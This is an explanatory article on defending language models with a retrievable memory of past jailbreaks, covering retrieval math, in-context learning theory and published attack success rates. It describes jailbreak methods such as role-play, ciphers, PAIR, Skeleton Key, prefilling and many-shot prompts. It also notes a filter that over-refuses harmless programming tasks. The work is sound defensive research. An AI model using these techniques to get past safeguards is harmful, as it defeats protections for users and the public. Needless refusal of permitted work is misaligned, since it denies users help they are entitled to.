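# Defending language models with a retrievable memory of past attacks

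## What a memory of past attacks is for

A defence memory is an external store of past attacks on a language model, together with the right response to each attack or a rule drawn from it. When a new request arrives, the system searches the store for entries that resemble it and uses them to decide how to respond. The model does not change. Most designs date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers have tested them mainly on small open models.

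Developers train chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse requests for harmful help, and the attacks, called jailbreaks, are prompts written to get a harmful answer anyway. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour, while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs. Every jailbreak has a harmful topic, such as a poison or a phishing email, and an attack strategy, which is the method of disguising the request. In role-play, for example, the user asks the model to speak as a character in a story. In encoding, the user writes the request in Morse code or a simple cipher. Attackers can use one strategy for many topics, so a memory that recognises only the topic may miss the same strategy when the topic changes.

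### Jailbreaks found after release

Testing before release does not catch every jailbreak. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. On June 12 the US government nonetheless imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, and Anthropic trained a new filter to block such requests. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The length of the suspension depended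 on a government order, so it doesn't show how long retraining takes, but it is typical for a jailbreak to be found late and for the fix to block some legitimate requests.

Attackers also reuse what works. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes tests in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This supports keeping a record of known techniques, but a record of exact prompts would be of little use because the next attack may combine those techniques differently.

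Attackers had publicly broken strong defences within hours of their release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a handful of examples. The obvious way to do so is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new material. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. A company that runs several versions of a model for different tasks would also have to repeat the work for each. This objection applies less to *Rapid Response* than Chen and colleagues suggest, because the strongest method in that paper retrains only a small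 filter in front of the model. Still, adding an entry to a memory of past attacks requires no training.

### How a request passes through the memory

The target model is the language model being protected. Many systems put a guard in front of it, a separate model or classifier that decides whether a request may reach it. Either the target model or the guard can use a defence memory, and either way the system must find the relevant entries among what may be thousands.

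Most designs do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a specialised model produces it in such a way that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b* when one treats them as arrows in space:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator of the cosine similarity is the sum of the two embeddings' position-by-position products, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a new request has the embedding (3, 4, 0), and the memory holds entry A at (4, 3, 0) and entry B at (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the denominator is 25 for both entries. For entry A, the numerator is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.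 For entry B, the numerator is 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, so the similarity is 12/25 = 0.48. The system would retrieve entry A first. Some designs rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in effect uses (1 + cos)/2, which changes the two scores to 0.98 and 0.74 and keeps their order.

The system then puts what it retrieves into a prompt. A stored attack with its refusal can serve as an in-context example, a worked example that changes the model's answer without training. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) write such a prompt as [*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*], where each *x*ᵢ is an earlier harmful request, each *y*ᵢ is a refusal, and *x* is the new request.

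All of these systems fit one general form:

*y* = *f*(*x*; *M*)

Here *x* is the request, *y* the response, *f* the model and *M* the memory. The weights of *f*, learned in training, stay fixed, and only *M* changes from one request to the next. Retraining would instead replace *f* with a different model. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) uses this form and starts with *M* empty. A guard uses the memory before the request reaches the target model. It computes *G*(*x* | *M*), which is either "safe" or "unsafe", and passes only safe requests to the target model. Unsafe requests receive a refusal.

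Because the changes are kept in *M*, a developer can read an entry, delete it, or use the same store with several models, including commercial ones whose weights the developer can't access. But if the search finds nothing relevant, the memory doesn't help, and the system has only the protection that the model and guard already provided.

Suppose a user asks the target model to play a retired chemist in a novel and explain, step by step, how he made a poison. The memory already holds an attack in which someone used a film script to ask for bomb-making instructions. The system embeds the new request, compares it with the stored attacks and retrieves the few most similar ones. One of the guards that Peng and colleagues tested receives the top five. In Hu and Hooi's system, a language model labels the request with its attack strategy, such as nested role-play, instead of embedding it, and the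 system fetches at most two matching rules.

The next step is to decide how to respond. Having the film-script attack in its prompt gives a guard a reason to block the chemist prompt. Hu and Hooi's system chooses between a strict refusal, a softer refusal and a normal answer, then passes that choice to the target model as an instruction. Chen and colleagues' system has no separate decision step, and the target model simply reads the retrieved examples and answers.

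In a system that updates itself, a judge then assesses the response. Hu and Hooi use a language model that scores harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system counts the attack as successful and writes a new rule that describes the disguise but not the topic. A safe response leaves the memory unchanged. Because the judge acts after the answer is given, the first successful use of a new strategy does harm before the memory has an entry for it. Peng and colleagues similarly assume that live services stream text to the user immediately, and that careful review, especially by people, is too slow to happen first. Hu and Hooi's system also writes no rule for a request that the labelling step marked as benign, even if the judge later finds the response harmful, so a disguise that passes as an ordinary question can succeed repeatedly without leaving an entry.

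### What separates the designs

Designs differ in what an entry holds, who reads it and who may write it.

| Work | What an entry holds | Who reads it | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A harmful request with a refusal | Target model | Developer, once, before use |
| Peng and colleagues (the few-shot guard) | An observed attack or a generated variant of it | Guard | Developer, after detecting an attack |
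| Chen and colleagues | A harmful request, often in disguise, with a refusal | Target model | Developer, with automatic generation of refusals |
| Hu and Hooi | A rule about an attack strategy | A policy module, which instructs the target model | The system, after a judged failure |
| Choi and colleagues | Conditions for blocking, paired with conditions for allowing | Guard | The system, after each judged pair of requests |

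An example is easy to collect but stays close to the wording of one attack. A rule covers more attacks, so a badly written one causes more harmless requests to be refused. Putting entries in the target model's prompt avoids the need for a guard, but they take up space there and can affect the model's ordinary answers. Using a guard keeps entries out of that prompt but adds computation. Choi and colleagues' system, for example, makes two language-model calls for each request before the target model begins. Having a developer approve every entry is slow but fairly safe. A system that writes its own entries reacts to live traffic, but an adversary can send traffic designed to put poisoned entries into the store.

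### Measuring the defence

A defence can fail by letting an attack through or by refusing a legitimate request, and each failure has its own rate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get through, as scored by a stated judge. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses:

ASR = harmful requests that get through / all harmful requests

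FRR = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

Choi and colleagues combine them in a score they call F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped and the share of harmless requests answered:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR))

The name can mislead readers who know machine learning, where F1 usually combines precision and recall. This version weights the two failure rates equally, regardless of how many harmful and harmless requests a test contains.

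One of their results shows how it works. They protected Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with RAD, an earlier guard that consults stored attacks. They then sent it 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, after disguising them with PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another gives in. They also sent 320 harmless counterparts. ASR was 36.9% and FRR 3.8%, or about 118 attacks that got through and 12 harmless requests refused. So RAD stopped 63.1% of the attacks and allowed 96.2% of the harmless requests:

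F1 = 2 × 0.631 × 0.962 / (0.631 + 0.962) = 1.214 / 1.593 = 0.762, or 76.2%

Without a guard, the same model had an ASR of 91.9%, an FRR of 1.6% and an F1 of 15.0%.

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a defence that does well on only one of the two measures. A guard that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but an FRR of 100%, so (1 − FRR) is zero and F1 is zero as well. An ordinary average would give it 50%. A system that answers everything also scores zero, because its ASR is 100%.

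However, F1 is a poor guide to how a defence would feel to its users. If a service received 100,000 requests, 100 of them jailbreak attempts, then at RAD's rates about 37 attacks would get through and about 3,800 harmless requests would be refused. The real number of refusals would probably be lower, because Choi and colleagues wrote their harmless requests to resemble the harmful ones, and most ordinary questions do not. Peng and colleagues instead measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions people asked ChatGPT, so an FRR from one kind of test cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

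ASR depends just as much on the judge, so a 10% ASR in one paper may not mean the same as 10% in another. Hu and Hooi calculate it in two ways. The first searches the response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if there are none. The second uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score how harmful the response is, with a threshold of 7 out of 10. They treat the second as their main measure because a defence that inserts refusal phrases can look better than it is under the first. Choi and colleagues use Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify responses as refusals or answers, and Chen and colleagues use a model trained for HarmBench to detect harmful content.

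The comparison should also include the undefended model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, argue that a defence should be judged by how much it adds to the model's own training, weighed against its effects on refusals, quality and delay. RAD lowered the success rate of PAIR attacks from 91.9% to 36.9%, a large improvement, though the second figure looks poor on its own. On a model that already refused most PAIR attacks, a 36.9% success rate could mean that the defence had achieved nothing.

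### From fixed examples to self-updating rules

The idea developed over about three years. In 2023, Wei and colleagues placed the same few refusal examples before every request. In 2024, Peng and colleagues turned to jailbreaks discovered after release. Their few-shot guard already looked up similar attacks, but a retrained guard did better in their tests. In 2025, Chen and colleagues built their defence around this lookup, using a large pool of refusal examples that developers extend whenever they identify a new attack. The 2026 systems by Hu and Hooi and by Choi and colleagues write and revise their own entries based on the attacks they encounter, and store general descriptions of strategies instead of examples.

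## Why stored examples change a model's answers without training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the preceding text, including the developer's instructions, any retrieved entries and the user's request. The model's weights determine how it turns that text into probabilities, so changing the text changes the probabilities without changing the weights. A model that would probably answer a disguised request may refuse it if the text before the request includes four refusals of similar requests.

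Stored examples can change a model's answers without training because of how the models work, but what a model computes when it reads the examples is less certain. It may infer what task they belong to, do something like a short round of training, or compare the request with the nearest stored case. Which of these it does affects how many entries a defence memory should retrieve, how varied they should be, and which attacks no entry can stop.

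### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that training documents tend to hang together. A model that can work out early on what sort of document it is reading will predict the rest better. They call this hidden property a latent concept and argue that a model reads a prompt full of examples in the same way, inferring the concept the examples share. On a small artificial dataset, both transformers (the design behind current chatbots) and an older kind of network learned from examples in the prompt. In symbols, with *c* for the concept, *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer:

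*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over all *c*

Training fixes the concepts and what each one predicts. The examples change only *p*(*c* | *x*), the weight on each concept.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "this is an attack". The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The system retrieves four examples, and each is three times as likely to turn up if the request is an attack as it is if the request is harmless. Each example therefore multiplies the odds by 3:

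0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 20.25

20.25 / (1 + 20.25) ≈ 0.95

The probability has risen from 0.2 to about 0.95, but this multiplication assumes that the four examples are independent evidence. If the second is a paraphrase of the first, the search will return it whenever it returns the first, whether or not the request is an attack, so its factor is close to 1. Four paraphrases of a single attack would leave the odds near 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.43. Most retrieved sets probably fall between these two cases, because a search for the entries most similar to a request tends to return entries that resemble one another.

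The factor of 3 also depends on how closely the examples match the request. A system that always fetches the four closest entries from a store of attacks will put four attacks before even a question about baking. Their presence is not evidence that the question is an attack, and a model that treats it as evidence will refuse too often.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence builds up in a real model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a psychopath, a narcissist or another persona. Their formula for the log of the odds that the model adopts the persona is:

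log odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *N* is the number of examples, γ is the strength of each, and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. As examples were added, the probability of a persona-matching answer barely moved at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. If α were 0.5, a value used here only for illustration, the four examples in the calculation above would count as 4^0.5 = 2, giving odds of 0.25 × 3² = 2.25 and a probability of 0.69. Bigelow and colleagues' examples were different questions, so evidence can grow more slowly than simple multiplication predicts even without duplicates.

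A good fit doesn't show that the model is carrying out Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule, and three curves not derived from it, to seven models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. On artificial data, the Bayesian curve extrapolated better than the power law. When fitted to the first 5% of examples, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference.

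### Examples as a short round of training

A different explanation is that the model's calculations on the examples amount to a training step whose result lasts only as long as the prompt. A simple predictor shows how this could work. Let it score an input *x* as *w* · *x*, with its weights *w* starting at zero, and train it on examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on, where *y* is 1 for "refuse" and −1 for "answer". One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on the squared error gives:

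*w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where η is the step size. The score for a new request *x* is then:

*w* · *x* = η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*)

The label predicted for the new request is the sum of the stored labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the request. A transformer's attention layers already compare the current token with earlier ones and add up information from them according to similarity. An attention layer can therefore produce the output that a freshly trained predictor would give, without any change to its own weights.

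*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that suitably built transformers can implement gradient-based learning. This work doesn't show that a chatbot learns this way when it reads a refusal. In their review, Arora and colleagues report that researchers who trained models from scratch on artificial data have variously concluded that the models approximate Bayesian inference, gradient descent, or different methods depending on the task, model size and training stage. The one-step formula also gives the same score regardless of the examples' order, whereas Xie and colleagues found that order mattered even on their small dataset. The implicit-training explanation is the least well supported of the three as an account of refusal, and attack success rates alone can't distinguish it from the Bayesian one.

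### The memory as a nearest-neighbour classifier

Retrieval is easier to analyse because it happens outside the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new item the label of the stored items closest to it. If a guard blocks any request whose cosine similarity to a stored attack is at least 0.9, each stored attack covers every request within about 26 degrees of it.

The request at (3, 4, 0) in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.48 to entry B and 0.96 to entry A. If the store holds only B, the request passes. Once a developer adds A, the guard blocks the request and anything else within 26 degrees of A, and no other decision changes. Deleting A restores the old boundary exactly. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it changes weights that the model uses for every request. If the store also holds harmless requests marked "allow" and the guard follows the single closest entry,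 the boundary between a blocked entry and an allowed one lies halfway between them. A new "allow" entry can then unblock requests that are closer to it than to any blocked entry.

The nearest-neighbour explanation is exact for a guard that only measures distance. When a language model reads the retrieved entries, the explanation is exact only for how those entries are chosen, though the model may then use them in a similar way. *The Bayesian Reflex* compares attention to a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging stored answers and giving the closer ones more weight. The one-step training formula has nearly the same form, so the nearest-neighbour and implicit-training explanations may describe the same calculation.

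Chen and colleagues tested how many examples of a new attack the memory needs before it can retrieve them reliably. They added entries for one attack to stores of between 500 and 50,000 entries, then checked whether the four examples retrieved for a new prompt came from the same attack. Accuracy approached 100% after 8 to 16 new entries for ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and hides it inside another task, and for Skeleton Key, which persuades a model to attach a warning instead of refusing. Skeleton Key prompts share much of their wording, which probably makes them easy to find. Accuracy was lower for requests translated into another language, which they attribute to multilingual prompts already in the store. The test shows that a few entries are enough for a recognisable attack, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that change their wording each time.

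### The theoretical case for in-context defence

Wei and colleagues turned the inference explanation into a theorem about refusal. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution *P*_H and a safe one *P*_S:

*P* = λ*P*_H + (1 − λ)*P*_S

Safety training pushes λ towards zero but, they argue, can't realistically make it exactly zero. They make three assumptions. First, a given request has the same probability under both distributions, and only the probabilities of the answers differ. Second, within either distribution, earlier examples do not affect the answer to the current request. Third, the two distributions are easy to tell apart, because a typical safe answer is more than *e*^Δ times as likely under *P*_S as under *P*_H, and the reverse holds for a typical harmful answer.

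Each refusal placed in the prompt then divides the odds of the harmful distribution by at least *e*^Δ. After *k* refusals those odds are at most:

(λ / (1 − λ)) × *e*^(−*k*Δ)

Because the odds shrink exponentially, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically. Wei and colleagues prove that the expected harmfulness of the answer comes within ε of the safe distribution's when:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

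When an attacker uses harmful examples to approach the harmful distribution, the middle term becomes ln(1/λ). With Δ = ln 3 (so each example counts for a factor of 3, as before), ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.001, four refusals are enough for the defender, while the attacker's bound is ten harmful examples. If safety training made λ a thousand times smaller, the attacker's bound would rise only to 16. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, too, one or two refusals had a measurable effect, while attackers needed more examples.

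The theorem guarantees only that the model will respond to that particular request much as *P*_S would, and it doesn't require *P*_S's response to be safe. It also can't explain role-play or ciphers. If both distributions give every request the same probability, rewording a request can't change the mixture, but these jailbreaks work by changing the model's behaviour through wording. The theorem also gives every refusal full weight, even a repeated one, which conflicts with the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues measured.

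An experiment in the same paper allows a rough check. Wei and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, a prompt that began with refusals, followed by an attacker's harmful examples and a harmful request. They used a search for refusal phrases and a judge model to score the attacks. The success rates were as follows.

| Refusals in the prompt | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
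|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The refusals helped in every case, as the theory predicts. If each one carried a fixed amount of evidence, it would also divide the attack's odds of success by the same factor each time, but the factor varied. The first refusal divided the odds by about 4.3 against one harmful example, 1.3 against five and 4.7 against ten. The second divided them by about 2 against one example and by only 1.1 against five or ten. Success rates average over many requests, so they aren't a clean measure of the model's odds on any one, but the results give much stronger support to the claim that refusals lower the odds than to the claim that each lowers them by a fixed factor.

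### Many-shot jailbreaking: the same mechanism used by an attacker

In the table's last column, ten harmful examples overcome two refusals. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used far more examples. Its prompts contained invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a new harmful question. On Claude 2.0, five dialogues had no effect on requests for violent, deceptive and similar content, but 256 worked consistently. Safety training had given the model a strong initial tendency to refuse, and enough examples outweighed it.

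The evidence that this is ordinary learning from examples comes from the shape of the curve. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of a harmful answer falls with the number of examples *n* according to a power law:

−log *P* = *Cn*^(−α) + *K*

Models also improved along the same kind of curve when given more examples of tasks unrelated to harm, such as trivia and logic questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law for harmful answers on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. Anil and colleagues also proposed a specific circuit inside the model that could produce such curves, but they did not test it.

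The formula also shows why more of the usual safety training doesn't solve the problem. That training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce α, the speed at which examples take effect. For example, suppose *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. The probability of a harmful answer is about 0.03% after one example and 37% after 64. If training raises *C* to 12, the probability after one example falls to about 0.0006%, but 144 examples still raise it to 37%. Arora and colleagues found something similar when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

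The content of the examples explains only part of their effect. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long stretches of harmless, repeated or even meaningless text could also weaken refusal in Llama and Qwen models when the instructions already pushed the model to comply. So a model may not discount duplicates as strictly as Bayes' rule requires, and some of the apparent effect of accumulating evidence may come from length. A defence memory usually adds only a few entries, which limits the risk that length will weaken refusal, but that risk is a reason not to retrieve dozens.

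Anil and colleagues found that examples only about discrimination failed to make Claude 2.0 comply with requests about deception, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. If refusals behave the same way, a varied set should protect against more new attacks than a narrow one. Similarity search favours a narrow set, which suits an attack already in the store but may be the wrong choice for a new one. Larger models in the same study also learned faster from harmful examples, so they might need fewer stored refusals. Anil and colleagues did not test either idea on refusals.

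Many-shot attacks and defence memories both rely on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues warn that blocking the attacks may be hard without also damaging useful learning from examples. A model trained to ignore examples in its prompt might ignore stored refusals too. Anthropic had more success with methods that leave the model's ability to learn intact and instead classify and modify the prompt before the model reads it. One of these methods cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

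### Measurements inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Removing this direction from the activations makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

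*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several directions linked to different kinds of refusal, but pushing activations along any of them has much the same effect. If stored refusals also have this effect, they could make the model refuse more harmless requests as well as the attack they match. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the activations still mark the request as harmful even though the model doesn't refuse, so a stored refusal would only have to restore the refusal response.

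The text around a request can change these internal signals. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations when 200 harmful requests are asked directly and when the same requests are wrapped in various scenarios. For 12 of the scenarios, adding the average difference to the activations of 50 strongly refused requests lowered an internal refusal score. The score comes from a classifier trained on activations, so it is indirect evidence about what the model would write.

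Bigelow and colleagues connect such directions to examples in the prompt. They added a persona direction to the activations with strength *m* and found that the log odds followed:

log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

where *a* measures how strongly the model responds to the push. Examples and a push along the direction simply add together, so a stronger push reduces the number of examples needed. Applied to refusal, the formula would mean that retrieved refusals have the same kind of effect as adding the refusal direction. That is still a conjecture, because the experiment used mostly yes-or-no persona questions on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, the push had no clear effect. The scenario measurements, for their part, show surrounding text weakening refusal. Neither experiment measures a stored refusal strengthening it.

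### What a stored example can't do

An example can make a model more likely to use an ability it already has. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, examples can at best make the model respond as its safe distribution would, and that response may still be harmful if the model can't tell that a ciphered message asks for a weapon. An entry can still help by linking the cipher itself to a refusal, but the model would then probably refuse harmless messages in the same cipher too. Stored refusals can help much more when the model recognizes the harm but answers anyway, as in the cases Zhao and colleagues found. Example refusals also seem to make better use of the model's ability to recognize harm than a bare instruction to be safe, which was less effective in most of Wei and colleagues' tests.

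The system must also retrieve an entry that fits. An example adds a factor to the Bayesian calculation only if it is more likely to appear for an attack than for a harmless request, which a poor match is not. Chen and colleagues found that fixed refusals unrelated to Skeleton Key gave only limited protection against it.

Stored examples change the model's answers only while they are in the prompt. If the developer empties the store or the retrieval service fails, the model handles the next request with its original weaknesses, no matter how many attacks the system has stopped before.

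## Storing attacks with refusals and showing them to the model

The simplest defence memory stores harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. The system puts a few pairs before the user's request, and the target model reads them before answering. The system has no guard, and no judge writes new entries. The earliest version, from 2023, gives every user the same pairs. Later versions search a large store for the pairs closest to each request.

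### Fixed examples

Wei and colleagues call their 2023 method in-context defence. They picked requests at random from AdvBench, a public set of about 500 harmful requests, sent them undisguised to Vicuna-7B, and stored them with its refusals. One pair is a request for a bomb-making tutorial and a short refusal saying that bombs are illegal and dangerous. The method puts one or two such pairs before every message, which adds about 2% to Vicuna's running time.

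They tested the pairs against PAIR and three attacks built by automatic search. GCG appends a string of optimised characters to the request, and its transferred version uses a string optimised on other models. AutoDAN evolves a readable passage to put in front of the request. For GCG and AutoDAN, the search ran with the refusals already in place, so the attacker could adapt to them. Where the refusal-phrase search and the judge model disagreed about an answer, people decided. The attack success rates on AdvBench were:

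| Attack | Refusals in the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | None | 60% | 21% | 35% | 1% |
| Transferred GCG | 2 | 4% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 59% | 26% | 43% | 20% |
| PAIR | 2 | 48% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| GCG, adapted to the defence | None | 95% | 38% | 63% | not tested |
| GCG, adapted to the defence | 2 | 75% | 20% | 24% | not tested |
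| AutoDAN, adapted to the defence | None | 91% | 54% | 55% | not tested |
| AutoDAN, adapted to the defence | 2 | 81% | 27% | 23% | not tested |

Showing the model two refusals helped wherever attacks had been succeeding, but the benefit varied widely. It nearly eliminated successful PAIR attacks on Llama-2 but hardly affected them on Vicuna. An attacker who could optimise against the refusals still succeeded on Vicuna at least three times in four.

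An independent test found less benefit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, applied in-context defence to six open models and asked them the harmful questions in XSTest, a public test set that also contains harmless questions with alarming wording. With the defence, three models answered fewer of the harmful questions and three answered more. Mistral-7B went from answering 28% to 35%, while the average across all six went from 18.5% to 18.1%. The questions used no jailbreak, and the undefended models already refused most of them, so the result doesn't contradict the figures for GCG and PAIR. But a developer can't assume that adding refusals makes a particular model refuse more.

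### Attacks that fixed examples miss

Chen and colleagues tried fixed refusals on Skeleton Key, the attack that asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The attack's average success rate over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B was 53.4% without a defence and 40.6% with the refusals. On Qwen, the success rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. With about 100 test prompts, that is about five extra successes and could be chance, but there is no sign that the refusals helped Qwen. Refusals of ReNeLLM prompts, which disguise the request in another way, did no better, leaving the average at 42.5%.

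Plain refusals can fail even more completely against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. This is mainly a threat to open models, which an attacker can run directly. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* that these attacks succeeded on Vicuna-7B 93.7% of the time with refusal examples and 92.5% with no defence, according to a judge model. Increasing the number of refusal examples from 2 to 16 had little or no effect on the models they tried.

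A different kind of example worked. In it, the assistant starts by agreeing, then says "however" and refuses. This cut the rate on Vicuna-7B to 15.2%. Plain refusals don't help a model that has already begun to agree, because they only show how to decline from the first word. The new examples show how to refuse after starting to agree. They also made most of the tested models refuse more harmless requests, and larger models were no less prone to this.

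### Safety Context Retrieval

In July 2025, Chen and colleagues presented Safety Context Retrieval at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The system chooses the refusals to suit each request and has three stages.

First, the developer fills the store. Chen and colleagues began with 50,000 undisguised harmful prompts and their refusals from the public dataset WildJailbreak. An embedding model with about 7 billion parameters turns each prompt into a vector for later searches.

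The second stage begins when someone identifies a new attack. The developer takes *n* harmful requests *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, applies the attack's disguise *a* to each, and stores the pairs:

*c*ⱼ = [*a*(*p*ⱼ), *F*(*p*ⱼ)]

Here *F* is an "oracle", a model that the developer trusts to refuse harmful requests. It receives the plain request *p*ⱼ and never the disguised version *a*(*p*ⱼ), so it doesn't need to be able to refuse the new attack. If a model could do that reliably, the defence would be unnecessary. Most safety-trained models refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and the developer can pair that refusal with the disguised request. Chen and colleagues stored 100 pairs for each new attack and recommend that a person check the generated refusals. The system cannot detect a new attack, and the developer needs enough examples of it, or an understanding of how it works, to produce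 the disguised prompts.

In the third stage, a user sends a request *q*. The system embeds *q*, retrieves the *K* closest pairs and asks the target model *f* for a response:

*y* = *f*([*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, *q*])

The system inserts the attack-refusal pairs into a fixed prompt template. The template instructs the model to help safely and ethically, introduces the pairs as examples of what not to do, and asks for a safe and ethical answer to the user's query. For example, one ReNeLLM prompt asks the model to complete a half-empty table, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, whose heading is the harmful request. The system retrieves other prompts about half-empty tables, each with a refusal, so the model sees several examples of refusing this kind of table.

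### How well retrieval works

In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues varied the number of matching examples in the prompt and reported that four brought the average attack success rate below 10%. Their main results, which match the figures they list for *K* = 4, suggest a higher rate, with Skeleton Key still succeeding 20.4% of the time. The pilot figure may be an average over attacks as well as models, because the three new attacks in the main results average 10.0%.

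The main tests used the same three models, with the HarmBench judge scoring the answers. Self-Reminder, one of the comparison methods, adds an instruction to be safe but no examples. These are the average success rates over the three models:

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| 50 harmful examples in the prompt | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
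| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieved refusals did best in every row. TAP, like PAIR, uses one language model to keep rewriting a prompt. Chen and colleagues treat the first four attacks as common ones that the initial store should handle. That store holds plain requests, so a search can match an attack's topic but not its disguise, yet refusals on a similar topic still beat fixed ones. For the last three attacks, the store held 100 examples of the attack itself, and the test used 100 more prompts made in the same way. A good result there shows that the defence copes with a known strategy applied to other requests, but it is little evidence of how the defence handles a strategy that the developer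 hasn't yet stored. Chen and colleagues accept that highly novel attacks may get through.

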